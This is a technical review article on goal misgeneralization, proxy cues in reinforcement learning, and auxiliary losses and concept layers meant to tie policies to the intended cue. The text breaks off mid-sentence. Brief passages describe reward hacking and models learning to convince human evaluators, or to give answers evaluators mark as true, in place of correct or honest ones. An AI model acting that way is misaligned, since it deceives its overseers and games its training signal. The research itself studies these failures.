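# Auxiliary signals that tie a policy to the intended cue, and why their protection weakens

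## How a policy comes to rely on the wrong cue

In machine learning, an auxiliary signal is an extra loss, reward term, or set of labels that developers add to a model's main training objective. Developers often add these signals to speed up learning. A more recent use is to make a model base its actions on the intended feature of its input rather than on another feature that happened to accompany it in the training data.

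In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The trained program is called a policy, meaning a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A cue is any feature of the input that a policy can use to choose its action. The intended cue is the one the designers want it to use. A proxy cue is another feature that matches the intended cue in training but can stop matching it later.

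### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which ended the episode. After 200 million training steps over 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agents were good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

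The coin was the intended cue and the right-hand end of the level was the proxy, but "the right-hand end" could mean a direction or a wall. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the policy had learned a direction. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, had learned something different. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The coin did somewhat affect the agents' movements, since they missed it less often than a policy that could not see it would.

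### Equal reward, different policies

The reward in CoinRun was specified correctly, since the policy received it only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads right end up in the same place and get the same 10 points. The training algorithm has no other information about which policy is intended. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of a network's parameters can both score well in training but behave differently on new inputs. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some functions more readily than others, and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

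More careful feedback does not remove the ambiguity if the feedback concerns only behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind about honesty, for a model that answers questions about facts its developers cannot observe. No training strategy that depends only on the model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. Even if every evaluation during training is correct, the strategy may instead produce a model that gives the answers human evaluators would mark as true.

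This matters even when the cues don't always agree. Suppose the coin is at the end of the level in 98 of 100 training episodes and somewhere else in the other two, and each coin is worth 10 points. A policy that always collects the coin earns 1,000 points. A policy that follows only the proxy earns at least 980, since it may still run into the coin in the other two episodes, so it loses at most 2% of the reward.

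*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this arithmetic into a theorem. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy goal can lead to clearly worse behaviour than the true goal. Let ε be how far short of the best possible return training may stop, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training but still counts as near-optimal in training. The theorem does not show whether training will find that policy, and even a few levels that separate the two goals can help training avoid it. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, although a score of 98% is still poor evidence about which cue a policy uses.

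### Why training often favours the proxy

When two policies receive the same reward, something else determines which one training produces. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler for the network to learn, or that are denser, meaning that they occur more often than the rewarded event. They illustrate density with a maze game in which an agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck. When the test reversed that ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless.

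A policy can also come to rely on a proxy because it learns the proxy sooner than the intended cue. Once running right earns nearly all of the reward, going for the coin would earn more in only a few episodes, so training does little to change the policy. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that goals learned early can persist through later training on a different goal.

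The colour-versus-shape case is a warning against listing the features that networks favour. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents seemed to favour colour over shape, going for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the only way to the gem led through the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They found that the original game shrank its images so much that lines vanished about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove that difference, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others, trained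 identically except for the random seed, still chose the gem.

Their explanation is that the agent receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so a policy can find a yellow line through either the red or the green grid and earn the same reward. Agents that had come to depend on the green grid treated a green line much like the yellow one from training. The explanation is incomplete, because on plain black backgrounds an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Still, it means that the proxy was mostly neither "colour" nor "shape" in the human sense. Brown and Young, working with different mazes and objects, found that shape usually influenced the agent more than colour. Nobody could have predicted the cue from a general rule,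 and in the first experiment even the seed affected it.

### Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the training reward. Shah and colleagues extended the definition to learning systems of any kind and added that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visits them correctly, so following the bot works. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that one too, which is goal misgeneralization. It kept accumulating negative reward, although its past reward was among its inputs. When they instead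 flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

Reward hacking can produce similar behavior, but its cause is a flawed reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as an agent optimizing a proxy reward that differs from the true reward, and so doing well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction, using "goal misspecification" to mean a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at producing correct answers.

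In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by applying the training reward to the bad behaviour. Reward hacking scores highly, while goal misgeneralization scores poorly. The distinction affects the remedy, because reward hacking requires correcting a faulty reward, whereas the reward in CoinRun had no fault to correct.

### The conflict test

A conflict test shows which cue a policy uses by presenting cases in which the intended cue and the proxy cue call for different actions. A good test reports how often the policy follows each cue. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses images in which an object's identity and its surface texture point to different classes, and reports the share that a classifier labels by object and the share that it labels by texture. *When Listening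 Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It pairs each instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training, then counts how often the robot completes the instructed task and how often it attempts the task that fits the visual cue. A single success rate would not distinguish a robot that follows the visual cue from one that does neither task.

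A measure of preference also needs a baseline for chance agreement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% choice rate as full preference.

Accuracy on ordinary test data cannot replace any of this, because those data come from the same source as the training data and the cues agree in the same way. It can even lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models, which take both images and text, to rate photograph quality. They added a sentence to each prompt stating that the image came from a good or a bad source. For one model, the sentence matched the human ratings on about 90% of training images. For a control model, they shuffled the sentences so they carried no information. The scores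 below are rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Sentence at test time | Model trained with the matching sentence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Matches image quality | 0.881 | 0.823 |
| Shuffled | 0.550 | 0.821 |
| Absent | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| Contradicts image quality | −0.027 | 0.819 |

Anyone choosing between the two models by the first row would pick the wrong one. That model's ratings have no relation to image quality on the last row, the conflict test. The effect was far weaker when the cue was an arbitrary letter, A or B. The model given this cue scored 0.843 against its control's 0.818 when the letter matched, and 0.799 against 0.819 when the letter was reversed.

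Accuracy can also miss the problem because an agent may run a needless web search on a mathematics question, ignore the results and still answer correctly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the decision to search. They gave an agent each question with and without a cue, such as a tag that merely looked related to web search, and compared how often it searched. This comparison directly measures reliance, which is how much behaviour changes when one cue changes and everything else stays fixed.

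All such tests can detect only a proxy that someone has already thought of. Ramanauskas and Şimşek came across the colour grids by following up an odd result.

### Adding a signal to the objective

If the main reward leaves the choice of cue open, designers can add a term that does not. The general form is:

total objective = main reward + λ × auxiliary signal

The auxiliary weight λ sets how much the added term counts. When two policies tie on the main reward, any λ above zero gives the one with the better auxiliary score a higher total, but training still has to find that policy.

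The added term can take several forms. An auxiliary loss is a term that the training algorithm differentiates directly through the network, for instance a penalty when the network's internal state fails to predict where the coin is, or when the network's answer changes with an irrelevant cue. A mixed reward combines the reward for completing the task with a term for how the policy completed it. Cue supervision supplies labels or examples that identify the intended cue. Designers can also leave the objective unchanged and add training cases in which the cues conflict, so that the main reward favours the intended one.

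Yang and colleagues used a simple mixed reward to discourage needless searches. A correct answer added 1, and each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary subtracted 0.5.

### Advantage and GRPO

A mixed reward affects the network only through the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the effect of the added term depends on the details of that algorithm. Most current algorithms use the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than some baseline, rather than the raw reward. They make an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger change.

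Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard for language models, trains a critic to estimate it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original work, and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, with the result divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO's success, though newer critic-based methods have revived interest in them.

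If two of four answers to a question are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if two answers followed the intended cue and two followed the proxy.

If two of the four correct answers each lose 0.5 for a needless search, the rewards become 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1, but the update now makes the needless searches less likely. A penalty of 0.05 would have given the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty when nothing else in the group varies. If two answers are wrong and the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the correct answer with a needless search has an advantage of about +0.3, so the update makes it more likely despite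 the penalty. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a smaller penalty has a proportionally smaller effect, but the answer with the needless search in the last group still has a reward above the mean.

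## Teaching the network to represent the intended cue

An auxiliary loss changes the network's internal features directly, while a mixed reward changes them through the advantage. The simplest version trains the network both to choose its next move and to predict the intended cue, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

### The prediction head

The shared layers of a policy network turn the observation into a list of numbers, called features. The policy head turns these features into a probability for each action. Designers can add a second output, the prediction head, which uses the same features to predict the cue. The auxiliary loss measures the error between this prediction and a label that gives the cue's true value. At each training step, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters of both the prediction head and the shared layers to reduce this loss, so the shared layers learn to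 produce features that contain the cue. Designers can remove the prediction head after training.

Let θ be the parameters of the shared layers, φ those of the policy head and ψ those of the prediction head. Training minimizes

L(θ, φ, ψ) = L_RL(θ, φ) + λ L_cue(θ, ψ)

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and L_cue the prediction error. The second term does not contain φ. However large λ is, the cue loss never directly changes how the policy head uses the features, only which features it has to work with. Suppose the features hold both the coin's position and the direction "right". In the original CoinRun levels, a policy head that reads only the direction earns full reward, while the prediction head reads the coin's position without error. Neither loss can then push the policy head towards the coin. The cue loss can still help earlier in training by making the coin's position easier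 to pick up, since training tends to favour cues that are easy to learn.

The labels can come from a simulator, which stores the true state of the game. Self-supervised prediction avoids labels by using a target that the agent will observe anyway, such as the next image, but the network may predict that image well without the intended cue.

Prediction can also help or hurt for reasons unrelated to any particular cue. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari agents to predict randomly generated signals. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, this raised the score and the feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. In complex games with frequent rewards, predicting the random signals could slow learning, presumably because it interfered with the real objective.

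### When predicting the state helps

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured when a prediction loss is worth having. The tasks are finite automata, machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive. In one family, the counters, the symbols are binary digits and the state is the remainder when the number read so far is divided by k. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. Its only reward is 1 if the episode ends in an accepting state, which for a counter means a remainder of 0.

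Since the rules of each automaton are known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate and express each policy's reward as a share of it. Allchin also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the true state from the policy's features, to find out what the network had learned. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The policies were recurrent networks with about 63,000 parameters, trained with PPO for about 384,000 episodes. The same kind of network learned the state perfectly when trained on state labels, so it had enough capacity for the task.

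The table gives averages over five seeds. The last column is the gain from adding a loss that predicts the true state.

| Counter size k | Reward, PPO alone | Probe gap, PPO alone | Reward added by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | +0.43 |

The loss adds almost nothing with two or three states, because the policy learns most of what it needs from reward alone. From k = 5 upwards it adds a lot, bringing the policy close to the optimum for k up to 9 and to about 0.89 for k = 11. Without the loss, results on the larger counters also varied widely between seeds.

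Allchin's proposed explanation is that random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In a counter, the current state's influence on the chance of success roughly halves with each random symbol that follows, so the final reward carries little information about an early action. The prediction loss, however, corrects the network at every step, regardless of how the episode ends.

The true state is usually unavailable outside a simulator, so Allchin also tried losses that need no state labels. Predicting the current symbol added nothing on two small tasks and sometimes lowered reward. Allchin then gave the agent an extra symbol at each step, which identified the state with probability β and was otherwise noise drawn from the same vocabulary. The auxiliary loss trained the network to predict the extra symbol before seeing it.

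For k = 5, reward was 0.50 when the extra symbol was always noise. When the symbol identified the state 10% of the time, reward rose to 0.90 and the probe gap to 0.38 without any prediction loss. Adding the loss raised them to 0.93 and 0.47, so the better observations alone accounted for 0.40 of the 0.43 gain in reward. The loss mattered more on episodes of 65 to 128 symbols, more than twice as long as any in training, where it raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80, although results also varied more between seeds. Changing the task to give the agent an additional action that froze the state worked nearly as well as the extra symbol, with reward reaching 0.89 without either the symbol or the loss.

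This is only indirect evidence about proxy cues, because an agent usually needs the state to do well on these tasks. Allchin also trained policies on 153 randomly generated automata. The probe recovered the state poorly on 106 of them, and reward reached 0.85 on only 2 of those. The study shows that a prediction loss can teach a network a cue that it needs but learns poorly from reward alone. It does not test whether the loss can determine which of two cues a policy uses when both earn the same reward, which is the problem in CoinRun.

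### Decodable but unused

A cue is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's features, and the policy uses the cue if changing it changes the action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, gives several reasons why a cue can be decodable without the policy using it. The probe may have picked up a different feature that correlates with the cue, or later layers may never use what the probe found. A flexible enough probe can even score well by fitting noise.

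Research on image classifiers had already distinguished the features a network learns from those it uses, notably *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). If retraining the last layer is sufficient for robustness, the layers below it must already represent the intended feature. In the notation above, the fault is then in φ, not θ, and a prediction head does not change φ.

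Later experiments changed features inside the network to test whether it used the information a probe could read from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, on a counting task. In the middle layers, replacing the features of the patches showing objects changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from those patches, but replacing their features no longer affected the answer.

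*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a language model represents a statement as true. The features most closely aligned with the probe often did not drive the model's answers. Removing features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for alignment alone.

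Allchin ran a similar test on the automata. On a task that rewards ending with the sequence 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but reward was only 0.41. On a related task, Allchin edited the features to encode a different state and checked whether the policy switched to the action suited to that state. In two of five seeds, the edit worked no more often than a random edit of the same size. In the most responsive seed, Allchin's edit worked 47% of the time.

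The edit worked better on policies trained with an auxiliary loss. In the seven that Allchin tested, it produced the predicted action 32 to 68% of the time, compared with 0 to 21% for random edits. So a prediction loss can produce a representation of the cue that the policy uses, at least where using it increases reward. But a policy can also stop using the cue while still representing it. In one run with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, reward collapsed to 6% of the optimum while a probe could still read the state with 78% accuracy, against a chance level of at most 20%.

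### Sending the action through a concept layer

One response is to leave the policy head no other route. A concept layer sits between the observation and the action, and each of its units has to predict a cue that people have named. The policy becomes

action = f(g(observation))

where g predicts the concepts and f chooses an action from them. The design comes from image classification, where researchers call it a concept bottleneck.

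Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to teams of robots playing tag. Their concepts included which opponent to pursue and whether that opponent was close enough to tag. As with a prediction head, they added the concept-prediction error to the reinforcement learning objective, but they also required the policy to act on the predicted concepts. An operator could change the robots' behavior during play by overwriting a wrong concept value.

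Some of their policies had a bypass, an extra set of units that carried other information around the concept layer. The researchers expected a wider bypass to make the policy rely less on the concepts, but left a full test to later work. Removing the bypass restricts a model to its concepts, which can considerably reduce its accuracy on the task, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

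Concept layers also need labels for the states that an agent visits, which can number in the millions. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels needed by alternating between training the two parts of the policy. They trained g on a small labelled set, froze it, trained f with PPO, and repeated the cycle as the agent improved and reached new states. They also trained several concept predictors and labelled the states on which these disagreed most. The method needed 500 labels or fewer in three environments and 5,000 or fewer in two harder ones, with no loss of reward. GPT-4o could replace the human labeller in only some of the environments.

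A policy can rely on the wrong concept even when its concept layer is accurate. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this in the Atari game Pong, where each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Their agents received the positions of all the objects from the game's memory, almost without error, along with relations such as the distance between two objects. They converted the trained policy into a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons that a person can follow. The tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on where the opponent's paddle was and largely ignored the ball.

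This happened because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both the concept-based agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of what mattered to the ordinary networks had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

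Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of concepts. Agents trained without the opponent concept could play both versions of the game. The concept layer made the proxy easy to find and remove, but someone still had to recognize it as a proxy, and the task had to be playable without it.

A further weakness, which researchers call leakage, is that a unit can carry information beyond its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual loss requires each unit to contain its concept but does not prevent it from containing anything else. For example, a unit meant to indicate whether a coin is visible might output 0.91 near the end of a level and 0.97 elsewhere. Both values mean "visible", but the next layer can use the difference to detect where the level ends.

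One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that such a layer cannot leak in this way if the concepts are also trained separately from the task. Layers that pass on continuous values are more prone to leakage when the concept loss has a low weight. Almudévar and colleagues keep the continuous values but add a third term:

total loss = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ (z_j − t_j)²

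Here z_j is the value of unit j, and β and γ are weights. For a yes-or-no concept, the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The new term pulls all the "visible" cases towards one value, which removes the small differences that could carry other information.

Leakage can also be tested. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained image classifiers after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carried no information about their images. A classifier that relies only on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design called LF-CBM leaked strongly. The same test could be run on a robot or game-playing policy, measuring reward instead of accuracy.

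### The same information as an input

Prediction heads and concept layers use the cue's label as a training target, so the network has to infer the cue from the observation and needs no label after training. Designers could instead give the policy the label as an input. *CDE* (2025), a reinforcement learning method that gets its concept labels from a vision-language model, uses them as training targets rather than inputs because they can be wrong.

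Another reason for caution is that a label in the input is itself a cue. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The tag "(Reward: 5)" followed the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" followed each wrong one. Every training answer was correct, so solving the question and copying the tagged option earned the same score.

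When Jia and Wu moved the "Reward: 5" tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97 to 100% of questions. Models trained on the same questions without tags did so on only 12 to 16%. When the tags were absent, the models trained with them still answered 72 to 78% of questions correctly on average, within about 8 percentage points of the models trained without them. They had kept the ability to answer the questions but did not use it when a tag was present. The nonsense tag "Florp" had the same effect, so the word "reward" was not responsible.

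Jia and Wu then varied the tag's reliability, meaning how often it marked the correct option in training. They did this most fully on mathematics questions in multiple-choice form. Tag-following rose steeply, passing the midpoint of its rise at a reliability of about 0.86 to 0.94. So a tag that was wrong in roughly one training example in ten could still have a strong hold on the model. On these questions, accuracy without the tag also fell, from 81–87% at a reliability of 0.5 to 32–41% at 1. The science questions of ARC-Challenge gave no such warning:

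| Tag reliability in training | Accuracy without the tag | Chose the wrong option when tagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 5.3% |
| 1.0 | 86.0% | 94.6% |

The tags did not need to be common either. In a run where only 61 of 6,000 training examples had tags, Gemma, one of the three models, was 48% accurate with a misleading tag, compared with 82% in a separate run without tags.

Telling the model to ignore the tag barely helped. With that instruction in the prompt, Qwen3 still followed the misleading tag on 97.0% of questions and Gemma on 100.0%. For Qwen3, the instruction corrected only 5 of 300 answers. Jia and Wu also put the instruction in every training example, and tag-following stayed above 99%. But the tag still marked the correct answer in all of those examples, so training did not penalize the model for disobeying the instruction. Both results come from a single training run per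 model, and the first used only one wording of the instruction.

It is also unclear how much of the tag-following came from training on tagged examples. A Qwen3 model trained on general instructions, with no tagged examples, followed a misleading tag on 59.7% of questions. Training on untagged questions may suppress a tendency the model already has. If so, the comparison with 12 to 16% overstates what the tags added.

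Extra information in the input sometimes helps. Most of the improvement in Allchin's five-state counter came from a symbol that sometimes revealed the state. The symbol was noise 90% of the time, and the agent could not tell when to trust it, so copying it would have worked badly and the agent still had to keep count. Jia and Wu's tag, by contrast, was always right in training, so copying it worked perfectly there.

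An instruction about cues can work if the training examples give the model a reason to obey it. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, trained models that combine text with images or sound. One task was to identify a film's genre, with the plot as the intended evidence and features of the poster, such as its colours, as the proxy. They froze the original network and trained several groups of small added matrices, with each group assigned to a type of evidence. The instruction sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each group:

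W′ = W + Σ g_k(instruction) × ΔW_k

W is an original weight matrix, ΔW_k is the change learned by group k, and g_k is that group's gate. The training target was the true label when the instruction favoured the intended evidence, and a label constructed from the proxy when it favoured the proxy. Ignoring the instruction therefore produced errors in training, unlike in Jia and Wu's experiment.

Chung and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded to small changes in each gate. The model was 2.59 times as sensitive to the gates for the intended evidence as to those for the proxy when told to focus on the intended evidence, and 0.45 times as sensitive when told to ignore it. Assigning the groups at random, instead of by type of evidence, nearly eliminated the difference. These ratios measure reliance on the added matrices, not on the plot or the poster. In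 a more direct test, the researchers removed the proxy features from the input, and FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of models trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

The method needs labels for both the proxy and the intended answer, so its designers must know the proxy in advance. They must also train the model to follow the proxy when instructed to. With a neutral instruction the ratio was only 1.14, so the model clearly favours the intended evidence only when prompted to.

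## Losses that make actions depend on the intended input

Ignoring the instruction raised the training loss on FiLoRA's examples, but it barely does so in most robot datasets. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm, usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. People tend to record one task many times in the same scene, so a drawer in the picture almost always goes with "open the drawer".

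### How little an instruction can be worth

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, worked out how much such a policy can gain by using the instruction. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action. The entropy H(a | v) measures how uncertain the action remains once the image is known, and H(a | v, ℓ) how uncertain it remains once the instruction is known too. If training scores a policy by the log-probability it gives to the demonstrated actions, these are also the lowest losses that a policy can reach without and with the instruction. Their difference is the conditional mutual information, which has two equivalent forms:

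I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

The last term cannot be negative, so the difference is at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If that is no larger than some small ε, then

best loss with ℓ ≤ best loss without ℓ ≤ best loss with ℓ + ε

If demonstrators open a half-open drawer in 98% of recordings and close it in the other 2%, H(ℓ | v) is 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The best policy that uses only the image opens the drawer 98% of the time, whatever the instruction. Its loss is only 0.14 bits higher than that of a policy that always follows the instruction, but it fails 98% of requests to close the drawer.

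The bound limits the incentive to use the instruction, but training might still learn those last 0.14 bits. Xu and colleagues expect that it won't, because a policy that ignores language is simpler. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much there was to learn from the instructions by training a robot policy without them and comparing its success rate with the ordinary version's on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboCasa and LIBERO.

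| Test tasks | Image only | Image and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, whereas in the other three LIBERO suites each scene goes with one task. The ordinary model scored 97.4% on Goal, so it learned to use instructions where the image didn't determine the task. The small gaps between the two columns on the other suites show that it had little need for instructions there, but not whether it used them, because the columns come from separately trained models.

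Another of their comparisons suggests that the ordinary model used its instructions as well as the images. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the image-only version reached a training loss of 0.13, while the ordinary version reached 0.08. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings, the image-only version almost never succeeded, while the ordinary version succeeded 55.2% of the time.

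### Rewarding the difference an input makes

If the main loss provides too little incentive to use the intended input, designers can add a term that rewards the input's effect on the policy's output. They measure this effect by running the policy once with the input and once without it, then comparing the outputs.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, applied this to vision-language models that answer questions about images. They had examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO and traced 67% of them to misreading the image. In their method, the model samples answers as in GRPO. The method then masks a random 60% of the image's patches and calculates how likely the same network would have been to give the same answers from the masked image. Training maximizes

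J = J_GRPO + γ KL(π ‖ π_mask) − η₁ H(π) − η₂ H(π_mask)

Here π is the policy given the full image, and π_mask is the policy given the masked image. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. The two entropy terms penalize randomness in the outputs, and γ, η₁ and η₂ are weights.

Wang and colleagues estimate the KL term as r − log r − 1, where r is the ratio of an answer's probability with the full image to its probability with the masked image. If the image makes no difference, r is 1 and the estimate is 0. If the full image makes the answer ten times as likely, the estimate is 6.7. If it makes the answer half as likely, the estimate is still positive, at 0.19, so the term measures the size of the image's effect but not its direction.

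The term also applies to every sampled answer, right or wrong, and it changes the network even when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. Only the GRPO part of the objective favours correct answers.

Average accuracy rose moderately, from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Relative improvements ranged from 4.4% to 17.5%, but the largest was over a 7-billion-parameter baseline whose training had collapsed. That baseline was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO gained most on questions that require the image, though about three quarters of that gain came from a single test of counting objects. In a manual comparison, errors from misreading images fell by 30.5%.

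Too large a weight ruined the model. These are the 3-billion model's average scores for different values of γ:

| γ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO alone) | 47.9% |
| 0.005 | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.3% |
| 0.02 | 49.9% |
| 0.04 | 34.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the KL term having no upper limit, which lets a model keep raising it at the expense of its answers. A collapsed model filled its reasoning with unrelated words. As the collapse set in, its outputs became more random with both the full and the masked image, so they penalize both entropies. At γ = 0.02 and without the entropy terms, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed but the 3-billion-parameter model did not. Penalizing entropy only for the masked image delayed the collapse, while penalizing it for both images prevented the collapse and gave the best scores. At γ = 0.04, using both penalties did not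 prevent it.

Masking the whole image made collapse happen sooner. Wang and colleagues think a completely black image encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content.

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also reward the model for responding differently to the original image and a masked version, but they penalize it for responding differently when added noise leaves the content recognizable. This penalty is a form of consistency training. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over mathematical and medical questions was 65.4% with GRPO, 68.1% with the masking term, 67.0% with the noise term and 69.7% with both. In their comparison, the method of Wang and colleagues reached 67.2%.

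This work was partly motivated by a test in which Gao and colleagues removed the images from benchmark questions. Models trained with GRPO lost very little accuracy, and a model trained with DAPO improved by 3.5% on one benchmark. They conclude that such models reason blindly. However, Wang and colleagues point out that many benchmark questions can be answered from the text alone. A model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is available. The reported accuracy gains are indirect evidence for the same reason, since they come from ordinary benchmarks and not from tests where the image contradicts the text.

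### LangForce

Lian and colleagues applied the same idea to robot instructions. Their starting point is Bayes' rule:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction raises the probability of the action, and the right side how much the action helps guess the instruction, beyond what the image reveals. An action scores zero if the image alone would have suggested it.

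LangForce needs both a policy that sees the instruction and one that does not, and it gets them from a single network by changing the order of the input. The network reads its input from left to right, and the part that produces movements receives only the network's output for 64 learned "query" tokens. When the queries come after the image but before the instruction, they can carry information only from the image. When they come last, they can carry both. The training loss is

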